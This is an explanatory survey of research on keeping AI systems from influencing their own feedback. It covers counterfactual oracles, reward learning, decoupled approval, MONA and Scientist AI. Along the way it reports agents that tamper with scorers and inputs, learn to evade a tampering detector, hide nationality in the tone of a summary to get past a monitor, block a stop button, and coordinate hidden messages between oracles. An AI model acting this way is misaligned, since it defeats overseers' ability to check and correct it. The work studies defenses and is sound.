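Changing the scoring rule does not solve the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule (one under which only the honest report is best), in some situations with a single self-fulfilling forecast, the forecaster scores higher by giving a different forecast. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence on the outcome, they construct rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as one likes to a self-fulfilling one. They prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes. Even a forecaster that always gave self-fulfilling answers could choose which one to give, such as a 10 percent or a 90 percent chance of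 a bank run.

### Hiding some of the answers

The counterfactual oracle keeps the scoring rule but breaks the link between the answer and the outcome. Each question goes through these steps:

1. The oracle writes its answer o, and the system stores it where nobody can see it.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer for good. Hiding it is the *erasure event*, E, which might have a probability of 1 in 100.
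3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody reads the answer. An automatic scorer waits for the true value F, takes it from a source that the designers chose in advance, and pays the oracle the score S(F, o).

The reward is therefore

R = I_E S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it does not. The expected reward for an answer is

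P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E]

Here P(E) is the probability of an erasure, and the second factor is the average score given that one happens. The probability of an erasure is the same for every answer, so it does not affect which answer is best. When an erasure happens, the answer can't influence F because nobody has read it. The proper scoring rule then works as intended, and the best answer is

o = E(F | E)

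which is the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. With squared error, the average score given an erasure is

−(variance of F) − (E(F | E) − o)²

The oracle can't change the variance, so it can only improve its score by bringing o closer to E(F | E).

The same result holds for a whole family of rules. Take any smooth curve g that always bends upward, such as g(o) = o², and let

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o)

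This score is the height, at F, of the line tangent to the curve at o. Averaged over the possible values of F, it is the height of that line at the mean of F. Each tangent line lies below the curve except where it touches it, so the average score is highest when o equals the mean.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also adapt the rule to questions about which of several things will happen. The oracle names an outcome and its probability, and the scorer sets F to 1 if that outcome occurs and 0 otherwise. With g(o) = o², naming an outcome with a probability of 0.5 earns 0.25 on average, while naming one with a probability of 0.2 earns 0.04. The oracle therefore names the most likely outcome and gives its true probability. It can also answer many questions at once, with the sum of their scores as its reward, and its answers can be of any length.

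### Why persuading the reader earns nothing

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and one answer in 100 is hidden. An honest forecast would score 0.9, while a message designed to persuade its reader to release the oracle would score only 0.1 as a forecast. The expected reward is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for the honest forecast and 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 for the message. If people read the message and release the oracle, its reward doesn't increase, because it has already received 0 and the episode is over.

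Everitt and colleagues show this in a causal influence diagram with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where nobody does. An arrow runs from the answer to the world where people read it, but no arrow runs from that world to the reward, which depends only on the answer and the other world. The oracle therefore has no instrumental goal of influencing its readers, although its answers may still influence them.

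### Predicting a company's profit

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so company 20 makes 6. If people do read it, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes 70 percent of what it would have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. For company 20, this gives

profit = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × forecast = 4.2 + 0.6 × forecast

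The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and it learned only from erased answers. It therefore learned to forecast 6 for company 20. When people read that forecast, the profit rose to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

If a predictor learned from published forecasts instead, a forecast of 6 would lead to a profit of 7.8, so it would next forecast 7.8. That would lead to a profit of 8.88, and its forecasts would keep rising until they settled at 4.2/(1 − 0.6) = 10.5, where the forecast equals the profit.

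| Predictor | Forecast for company 20 | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | 6 | 6 | 7.8 |
| Predictor trained on published forecasts | 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 |

In the experiment, the oracle's error fell to zero on the answers that nobody read but not on the ones that people read. When the oracle forecasts the profit a company would make if nobody read the forecast, the reaction to reading it raises that profit by 30 percent, so the remaining error is largest for the most profitable companies. For example, Company 1 makes 32.5 after a forecast of 25.

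The example is harmless, and a user might well prefer the forecast of 10.5, which is correct once published. But the predictor that gives it has learned to account for its own influence. In the bank example, such a predictor has an incentive to cause a bank run.

### Learning from a random sample of questions

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design in terms of ordinary machine learning. In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that come with the correct answer, called a label. An erasure means that the system has picked the current question as a training example. Whoever or whatever produces the label may see the question but must not see the oracle's answer. Training continues for as long as the oracle is in use, so the oracle can adjust as the world changes, though it may perform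 badly while adjusting.

After the oracle answers, the system randomly decides whether to hide the answer and use it for training. Paul Christiano argues in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that an AI that can't predict which answers will become training data can't behave differently in training and in use. But this guarantee is statistical. If an oracle gives a dangerous answer to one question in 10,000 and the system hides one answer in 100, people will still read about 99 percent of the dangerous answers.

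Training data are also scarce. At the same rate of erasure, 10,000 questions provide only 100 training examples, and a question about next year's profits takes a year to score. More frequent erasures would speed up learning but deny users more answers. Rubi and Johannes list cost and slowness among the drawbacks of this training in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. Designers could first train the oracle on historical data and use erasures only to keep it up to date. But the oracle's forecasts cannot influence outcomes that have already happened, so this early training does not show whether it will take its influence into account later.

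### If the oracle cares about later questions

The argument that the oracle gets no reward for persuading people assumes that its reward is episodic, as does the argument for the low-bandwidth oracle. An oracle that also valued reward from later questions could use an answer that people read to gain control of the scorer for those questions. Ending the episode before anyone reads the answer would not remove that motive.

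Commenters on Wei Dai's post discuss whether training could produce such an oracle. One describes a learning algorithm that scrambles a model's parameters whenever the model fails a question and leaves them alone whenever it succeeds. Each decision to scramble depends only on the current question, but the models that last are those that keep succeeding, including any that arrange their own later success. Ordinary gradient descent has no obvious mechanism that favors such models. If a model gives a worse answer now to make later questions easier, the update for the current question pushes it away from doing so.

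Even so, another commenter thinks a system trained this way might come to care about later episodes because this goal is more natural than one that stops at an artificial boundary. Rubi and Johannes find it plausible that many training procedures produce oracles that care only about the current question, but they know of no way to make this more likely.

### More than one oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if the system hides an answer, people must not put the same question to another oracle. Suppose they ask a second oracle about company 20 and read its forecast of 6. The profit becomes 7.8, and the first oracle's scorer records that number, although nobody read the first oracle's answer. Training now pushes the first oracle toward 7.8. If the second oracle also learns from occasions when people read the first one's forecasts, each comes to predict the effect of the other:

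o₁ = 4.2 + 0.6 o₂

o₂ = 4.2 + 0.6 o₁

The only solution is 10.5 for both, the same self-fulfilling forecast that the design was meant to avoid.

This could happen even if users are careful. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices in a world where people can't see its forecast but can see the other's. A single oracle can have a similar problem if users respond to a missing answer by rephrasing the question, because the answer to the new version may reveal the hidden one.

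If all the oracles shared a random device, it could hide all their answers on a subject at once, and each would again learn to forecast 6. Developers would have to cooperate on this, though they may be competitors. Designers could also try to have each oracle predict a world in which no oracles exist, but nobody can occasionally create that world to collect training data. That world might also be too different from the real one for the forecasts to be useful.

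Oracles might also help each other deliberately. An oracle that treats its own choice as evidence of what similar oracles will choose could hide a harmful message in the last digits of a forecast, with very little loss of accuracy, expecting another oracle to do the same. If people read the other oracle's message while the first oracle's answer is hidden, the message could lead them to tamper with the first oracle's scorer. The danger depends on the oracles reasoning in this unusual way, but an episodic reward would not prevent it, because the help would arrive before the current episode ended.

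### A forecast for a different world

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer assumes nobody reads it, which is always false for the people who ask, since they intend to read and use the answer. An investor who hears that company 20 will make 6 still needs to know what it will make now that everyone has heard that forecast.

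For some questions, the useful forecast is the one that assumes nobody will read it. A city that asks about flood damage wants to know what will happen if nobody acts on the warning, so that it can prevent the damage. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, observes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because of the warning. A user who understands how others will react can also correct the forecast for this, as the formula for company 20 does when it turns 6 into 7.8. The correction becomes less reliable when the answer is complicated or the reaction is hard to predict.

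Heitzig worries less about an answer's influence than about the oracle's freedom to choose among several self-fulfilling answers. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if the oracle announced it. He proposes that the oracle report a range according to a fixed rule, which leaves it nothing to choose. Under certain conditions, the range runs from the value without any information to the self-fulfilling value that people would reach by asking repeatedly. The main conditions are that higher forecasts never lead to lower outcomes, and that announcing a range never causes an outcome outside those its individual values would cause.

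For company 20, the range would be 6 to 10.5. If people acted on any single number in it, the profit would be between 7.8 and 10.5, so the range would remain correct, but it is less precise than a single number. For the startup, Heitzig also considers a wider version of the rule that includes all three self-fulfilling values. The range would then be 0.1 to 0.9, which would give the founder very little information.

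In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead have the predictor estimate what would happen if the system released a particular answer. Separate code, which people can audit, decides what to release. If several answers would be self-fulfilling, the code chooses among them by written criteria. The choice still affects the world, but the trained predictor doesn't make it. An earlier proposal from the same research programme, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, still asks about an answer that has no effect, and adds a second copy of the system to judge whether revealing the answer would cause harm.

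### Questions that an automatic scorer can settle

Nobody is allowed to read an erased answer, so a program has to score it. This works for questions about share prices, rainfall and election results. A question about whether a medical treatment will work is suitable only if people test the treatment after an erasure, without having read the answer. Otherwise, the oracle has no outcome to learn from. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the quality of the answers people read depends on how well the system scores the erased ones.

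When a question asks for a plan or an explanation, the scorer has no single number to check the answer against. The oracle can instead be asked to predict what a particular expert would write in reply. After an erasure, the expert writes a reply without seeing the oracle's, and a program measures how similar the two are. Christiano proposed a related scheme in which a system predicts what a person would have told it to do. Predicting the expert's reply can save the expert time, but the oracle is rewarded for matching that reply, not for improving on it. A simple similarity measure may also reward matching the expert's phrasing more than the content.

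### Tampering with the scorer or the chance of erasure

Armstrong and O'Rourke claim the design is safe provided that nobody and nothing can manipulate the automatic scorer. Hiding the answer removes the oracle's motive to tamper with feedback by influencing readers, but the oracle still benefits from a higher score after an erasure. Suppose the chance of erasure is 1% and an honest forecast scores 0.9. If the oracle could make the scorer return 1, tampering would increase its expected reward from 0.009 to 0.01. The gain is small, but an oracle that maximises reward will take it if tampering carries no penalty.

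The oracle could gain by reward-function tampering if, for example, a bug made the scorer run part of the answer as code. It could gain by input tampering if it could change the database where the scorer looks up the company's profit. A strict numerical format would block the first route, since a forecast such as 6 contains no code. The sandbox has to protect the database, because neither the format nor the erasure does.

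Alex Turner objected in the comments on Wei Dai's post that making the scorer hard to hack runs into the same problems as building a secure box. Wei Dai replied that the risk should be much smaller if the oracle's output stays in memory until a simple program compares it with an independent label. Another commenter added that gradient descent does not train a model to hack a scorer if no hacking happens during training.

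Wei Dai then pointed out that a model whose goal is to bring its answer close to the label behaves the same as one whose goal is to make the scorer output a small error, until one of them finds a way to tamper. Even the first model could try to change the label. A safe model would have to minimise its error while acting as if it had no influence on the label, which Wei Dai calls a rather unnatural kind of agent.

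The oracle may also have a reason to change how often erasures happen. If scores run from 0 to 1 and its forecast would score 0.9, raising the chance of an erasure from 1% to 100% would raise its expected reward from 0.009 to 0.9. If the score is minus the squared error, the oracle has a reason to avoid erasures, because any error gives it a negative score, while it gets 0 when people read the answer. The oracle must therefore be unable to influence the random device, and the chance of an erasure must not depend on the answer. An automatic filter that withheld alarming answers and sent them to the scorer would break this rule, because the oracle could then cause an erasure by writing something alarming.

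As with the low-bandwidth oracle, a hostile AI or group might take control of the scorer before the oracle receives its reward. The attacker could then give the highest rewards to answers that would have helped it if people had read them. The oracle does not know in advance which answers people will read, so it would give the same harmful answers to its users. Questions that the scorer can settle quickly leave less time for such a takeover.

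### Erasing the answer only in the plan

Holtman proposes a version that never hides an answer from its users. The system learns a model of the world from its observations, then plans with an altered copy in which people always see a blank screen. It calculates how well each possible answer would predict events in that copy and displays the best one in the real world. If its model of company 20 is accurate, it predicts a profit of 6 in the altered copy and displays 6.

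This is an example of *counterfactual planning*, in which a system chooses its action using a model that its designers deliberately made different from the real world. Users receive every answer, and there is no random device to tamper with. The score is calculated inside the plan, so a system that follows the plan gains nothing by changing a scorer in the real world. In this respect, it resembles an agent that judges the future by its present reward function.

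The system has to predict what people will do when they see a blank screen, which is difficult because it has never shown them one. Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures provide this experience. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when the oracle answered some other question, since people learn as little about company 20 from an answer about rainfall as from a blank screen. If the model had learned only from published forecasts, it could easily treat a blank screen as a forecast of 0 and predict a profit of 4.2 instead of 6.

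Other oracles are also a problem, because if the people in the plan respond to a blank screen by asking a different oracle, the system predicts a world that contains that oracle's answer. The calculation also needs a separate planning program with a model that designers can alter. A language model that produces its answer directly from a trained network has no obvious place to insert the blank screen.

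Holtman uses the same method for an agent with an emergency stop button. The agent plans as if pressing the button had no effect on it, so it has no direct reason to stop people from pressing it. It may still have an indirect reason, because the button also affects how people behave. Suppose the agent earns reward for making paperclips and predicts that people would help if it threatened them. If it also predicts that people without access to the button give in more readily, its best plan may begin with blocking access to the button. Holtman recommends using several independent safeguards together.

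## Feedback that the system's actions cannot change

People can't hide what a cleaning robot does to the floor the way they can hide an oracle's answer. A system that acts in the world can often reach the sensors, programs and people that score it, and a sandbox that blocked all access to them might also stop it from doing its job. Several designs therefore let the system act but are meant to break the causal path from its actions to the feedback it learns from.

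### Learning the intended reward from people

On the grid of rocks and diamonds, an ordinary agent gains by flipping the reward parameters stored in the computer. A *direct learning* agent has no reason to flip them, because it tries to maximise R(Sₜ; Θ∗), the reward under the parameters that the designers intend, rather than the stored reward. It can't observe Θ∗, so it gives each possible value a probability and treats what people say and do as evidence. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is one such design.

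Everitt and colleagues analyse it with a causal influence diagram in which D₂ is the data that the user provides at step 2. The diagram includes these paths:

A₁ → D₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

Θ∗ → R₃

No arrow runs from an action to Θ∗ because nothing the agent does now can change what its designers intended. The agent can influence the data, but the data affect the reward only through the agent's later decisions, so its only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative. This argument depends on the same three conditions as judging plans by the current reward function, applied to the user's data.

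The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(Θ | D) ∝ P(D | Θ) × P(Θ)

Suppose an agent thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. If an expert who is right 90 percent of the time says "diamond", the probability of diamonds rises to 0.9. A fool who always says "rock" provides no evidence, so the probability stays at 0.5. An agent that knows this has no reason to visit the fool, unlike an agent rewarded for collecting whatever the latest feedback named.

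The safety claim depends on P(D | Θ), which is a model of human behaviour. The designers have to supply this model because the agent never observes Θ∗ and so can't check how often people's statements match it. A common model, in which people mostly act in ways that serve their goals but make some random mistakes, does not describe a user who has just heard a leading question. If the designers' model wrongly rates the fool as 90 percent reliable, one visit leaves the agent 90 percent sure that the user wants rocks. The agent ends up with the wrong goal even though it did not visit the fool to get an easier one. An agent that underrates its user's reliability can also ignore a sound correction.

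Even with a correct model, the agent may gather information by unwelcome means. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. Suppose the right objects earn 1 per step, the wrong ones lose 1, and 100 steps remain. If the agent thinks either kind is equally likely to be right, its expected total is 0 whichever it chooses, and learning which is right raises that total to 100. The diagram does not rule out interrogation as a way to learn this. The agent would avoid it only if it believed that the intended reward also penalizes the user's distress.

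### The reward function a safe policy would have produced

Another design does not require the designers to model how people's statements relate to their wishes. They choose a fixed policy that they trust not to manipulate anybody, such as walking up to the user and waiting there. The agent predicts which reward parameters Θ̃ₜ the user would have given it under that policy, and maximises the sum of

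R(Sₜ; Θ̃ₜ)

The states Sₜ are the real ones the agent brings about, while the parameters come from the hypothetical world. Everitt and colleagues call this a *counterfactual reward function*.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, explain the idea with an envelope. If people tell an agent to maximise the reward function written in the envelope an hour ago, it can't change the instruction. If they tell it to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. If they specify the one the envelope would have contained in an hour had they never switched the agent on, the agent can still write a message, but that message gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

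The causal influence diagram, like the counterfactual oracle's, has two copies of the world. The agent's actions can affect the real parameters but not the hypothetical ones, and only the hypothetical ones affect the reward. The agent may still benefit from making the real parameters a better guide to the hypothetical ones, so it again has a reason to gather information. On the grid, an agent that has learned how the user makes corrections predicts that the user would have chosen diamonds, so it gathers them.

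The agent can learn to make this prediction from experience, provided that people respond to the same events in the same way in both worlds. But it may ignore real corrections. A user who sees a robot scratch the furniture will mark that as bad, but a user who had only watched the robot stand still would never have thought of it. The design then loses much of the benefit of continuing feedback, which lets people object to behaviour they did not foresee. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in the learning process, so that its user can switch to a simpler one if problems arise.

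### What makes a learning process uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues call a way of learning a reward function *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world settle which function is right, and the agent's experience only helps it find out what those facts are. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where h is everything the agent has done and observed, and the sum runs over the possible worlds μ. The agent's actions can change which world it believes it is in, but they can't change which reward function belongs to each world. Direct learning and counterfactual reward functions both have this form.

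Armstrong and colleagues illustrate their terms with a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which career the first parent asked recommends. A banker earns a reward of 10 and a doctor earns 1. If the parents are certain to agree, but the child doesn't know which career they favor, the process is uninfluenceable, because either parent would give the same answer. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is *riggable*, because the child can determine the career by choosing whom to ask first.

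A process can be unriggable but still influenceable. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The odds are the same whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't make banking a more likely answer. But if the parents would give different answers, the child's choice of whom to ask determines which career is right.

This weaker condition is not enough for safety. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns reward if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

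Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a small grid, with money to collect for the banker, a stethoscope for the doctor, and a penalty of 0.1 per step. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared an ordinary learner with one that used the reward function it would have learned if it had gone straight to the mother.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its true reward | Reward of the counterfactual learner |
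|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, but the learner doesn't know which | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary learner can already predict the answer, but it has to hear the answer before banking counts. In the second row, the learner avoids asking. Until somebody answers, its reward is an even mixture of the two functions, so the money seems worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. An agent that could speak to its designers would have a similar reason to avoid a conversation it expected to end in a correction.

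The counterfactual learner does well partly because the researchers decided in advance that the mother was right. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one must settle a great deal beforehand, including definitions of "asking" and "parent" precise enough for a machine.

### Judging an action the agent did not take

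The designs described so far need an agent that plans with an explicit model of the world and of people. *Decoupled approval* is a smaller change to ordinary training. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts from an agent that learns from approval, a number for how much a supervisor wants a given action in a given situation. The supervisor takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to maximise approval for the current step. It can still gain by taking an action that immediately corrupts its own approval score.

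To prevent this, the training program has the supervisor judge a different action from the one the agent takes. Each step goes as follows.

1. In state s, the program draws two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out the action a, while the query k is only a proposal.
2. The action a changes the state to s′.
3. The supervisor judges the query. The approval δ(s, k) reaches the program with any corruption c that the new state causes, as d = δ(s, k) + c(s′).
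4. The program updates the parameters according to the query:

θ ← θ + α d ∇ log π(k | s)

Here α is the step size. If k were always the same as a, this would be the ordinary rule.

Suppose the agent can either work, which earns an approval of 1, or tamper, which earns an approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever score it receives. It currently does each half the time.

| Action under judgement | Score if the agent took that action | Average score if it is an independent query |
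|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Tamper | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

Under ordinary training, tampering scores 9 points higher than working. With independent queries, tampering raises the scores for both by an average of 5 points, so working still scores 1 point higher.

Uesato and colleagues prove this in general. The corruption depends on a, and the program draws k independently of a, so the corruption's average contribution to the update is

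E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The second factor is always zero, because the action probabilities must add up to 1 and raising one lowers others. Corruption therefore doesn't change the average update, though it can make individual updates much noisier.

The proof assumes that tampering shifts the scores of all queries equally. This assumption fails for what Uesato and colleagues call *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise the score only for queries about themselves. For example, an assistant might persuade its supervisor that persuasion is good. If tampering adds 10 only to queries about tampering, and the agent tampers with probability p, those queries score 10p on average while queries about work score 1. Training then favours work when p is below 0.1 and tampering when p is above it. This fits the researchers' suggestion that the method may be safe if such actions are rare enough. The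 method also cannot help if tampering replaces every score with the same number, because the scores then contain no information about the supervisor's preferences.

### A world where the reward is a pair of blocks

Most simulated environments deliver the reward through a channel that the agent can't touch, so researchers can't use them to test whether a design prevents tampering. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated three-dimensional world without such a channel. It stores each score as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push or throw. Moving one block corrupts the score for a single step, while moving the other corrupts all later scores.

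Uesato and colleagues trained agents there to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to collect the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent received ever differed from the true score by more than 10.

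| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
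| True reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the secure channel had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6 percent tampering rate is presumably accidental. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient, the kind of rule shown above, matched that rate. However, most of the improvement came from giving approval one step at a time, which cut tampering from 78 to 18 percent even without decoupling, because those agents disturbed the blocks only when they came across them on the way to the apples.

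The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent that had trained against it tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes. That agent learned to alternate between the blocks, moving each a little at a time. Decoupled approval did not penalize tampering, so the agent had no detector to evade.

The approval in these experiments was unusually good. It came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, whereas human supervisors would make mistakes and have to judge actions whose results they never saw. Each agent also needed around 100 million steps, far more than people could supervise. On the other hand, Uesato and colleagues say that moving the blocks does not strictly satisfy the assumption of equal shifts, so the method worked even where the proof's conditions did not fully hold.

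### Training one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply the idea of short-sighted training to language models. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Instead of total reward, a MONA agent learns to choose its action at step i for

rᵢ + approvalᵢ

where rᵢ is the reward for that step alone and the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The agent can therefore learn a long plan, but only if the overseer sees the point of each step. In the causal influence diagram, no later state or reward affects what the agent is maximising at step i, so it has no instrumental goal of setting up a hack for later. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

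Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA on two language-model tasks, each only two steps long, using Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 1, and the code then passes 60 percent of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because they lead to a total of 2 rather than 1.6. MONA gives the model no reason to prefer them because both kinds of test earn 1 at the first step. In the experiment, both methods used the same scores. Ordinary training produced trivial tests and poor code. MONA earned less observed reward, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

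In the other task, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions, and the model did about as well as it could without that information.

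The encoding may not have been a response to the monitor. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it. They think Gemini already tended not to mention nationality. The experiment is therefore better evidence that two steps of training can come to produce a hack together than that monitoring makes models conceal things.

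A third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can tamper with this input by blocking the view with one box, and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original researchers' data that an ordinary neural-network agent hacked in 91.5 percent of episodes and did the task properly in 7.7 percent. With MONA and perfect approval, the agent hacked in 0 percent and did the task properly in 99.9 percent.

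### Where the approval comes from

Those results depend on how the overseer decides on approval. Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each loan summary by how well a second, fixed model decided on the loan after reading it. The hack came back because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed model to use nationality. The overseer has to judge whether a step looks sensible in advance. If it instead waits for the final result and uses that as the approval, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

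Several options lie between these extremes. An overseer might approve only steps that fit a plan they could complete themselves, which is very safe but restrictive. They might instead predict how useful a step will be given how the agent would use it, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be the right choice in many cases. They could also consult a prediction market, but traders who noticed the hidden nationality might correctly forecast a high score without mentioning that the agent was cheating.

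Heath replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with approval from small models that had learned to recognise intended and hacked behaviour. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task properly only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiments, and most settings were run only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack, so the result does not show whether learned approval is safe.

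### What short-sighted training gives up

MONA should also reduce performance when the approval is good, because the agent can't learn a strategy whose value the overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it, but it turned out to be brilliant. In Go, missing such moves would only make the agent play worse, since the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is flawed, a strategy the overseer doesn't understand may be a brilliant solution or a hack, and the overseer can't tell which.

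MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, the model could still have hard-coded the answers to its own tests when it wrote the code. The same limit applies to tampering. The apple-collecting agents that learned from approval of the action they took were also short-sighted, but they still disturbed the blocks in 18 to 26 percent of episodes. Decoupling addresses part of this problem, so the two methods complement each other.

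Single-step reward hacking is common in language models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes models trained to write one reply at a time, which a reward model scored. Their scores kept rising while their results on a separate benchmark, MindEval, first improved and then declined. Training over whole conversations produced the same pattern and some of the same tricks, such as asking several questions at once. This suggests that a short horizon offers little protection when the reward model is easy to fool within one reply, although the experiment did not test MONA.

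Designers can shrink the steps until an overseer can judge each one reliably. For a very capable agent, the steps might have to be very small, and a coding agent that takes hundreds of them would need hundreds of judgements per task. MONA also removes only the incentive that this training creates, so a model with aims from other training might still carry out a hack over many steps.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. That advice looks less sound since 2026, when OpenAI's models exploited one of its internal systems for more than two months before the company found out.

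## Training a predictor without rewards from the world

MONA and decoupled approval still train a system on scores for its behaviour, so it can gain by misleading whoever gives the scores. Another approach drops these scores and trains a system only to explain a fixed collection of data, so nothing its answers later cause can improve its result in training. The main proposal of this kind is *Scientist AI*, an oracle that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* introduced the design in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues developed it more formally in 2026.

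### Many theories, one answer

Scientist AI has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories about what causes what, and an *inference machine* uses them to estimate the probability of an answer Y to a question X. The world model does not settle on one theory. It gives each theory T a weight:

weight of T ∝ P(data | T) × 2^(−length of T in bits)

The first factor measures how well the theory predicts the data, and the second favours short theories. If two theories predict the data equally well and one is three bits shorter, the shorter one gets eight times the weight. The answer is an average over all the theories:

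P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | X)

P(T | X) is the theory's share of the total weight, given what the question assumes. Suppose two equally weighted theories explain everything known about a drug, but one gives it an 80 percent chance of causing harm and the other gives it none. Their weighted average is a 40 percent chance of harm. A neural network trained in the ordinary way could settle on the second theory and call the drug safe, because both theories fit the data equally well.

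The world model and the inference machine are separate because describing how something works can be much easier than answering questions about it. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. Developers could use the world model to generate as many artificial examples as their computing power allows, and train the inference machine on those. More computing power should then bring the inference machine's answers closer to the correct average, though it can't supply facts missing from the data.

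Much of the available data is text written by people, which may be false or self-serving. Bengio and colleagues therefore want developers to sort the data first, a step they call *contextualisation*. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven results enter as facts. Everything else enters as a statement by a particular person, and the system has to infer whether it was true. A model that learns to continue human text may pick up people's habits of deception and self-protection, whereas this system treats such text as behaviour to explain. LawZero, the non-profit developing the system, writes in *The Case for Scientist AI* that the system would treat the words "ignore all previous instructions" only as evidence that somebody had written them.

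### A score that the world cannot change

The first safeguard isolates the training objective from the world. The training program calculates the objective from the fixed data and the preference for short theories, and it changes only the system's parameters. In a causal influence diagram, no path leads from an answer through the world to the score.

A counterfactual oracle can score higher if the records later used to score it are changed. Scientist AI learns only from values that people recorded before it answered, so it gains nothing by falsifying later records. It also gains nothing by flattering readers, because their opinions aren't part of its objective. This safeguard removes the motive for input tampering and feedback tampering. It also removes the motive for reward-function tampering, as long as answers can't reach the training program. The system also can't choose easy observations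 to predict, which the prediction-seeking agent did with its delusion box.

Bengio and colleagues call the full requirement *consequence-invariance*. The objective, the rule for updating parameters and the choice between saved versions must not depend on what happens when people use the answers. For example, developers may not publish market forecasts from two versions and keep the more accurate one, because that version's forecasts may have come true by moving the market.

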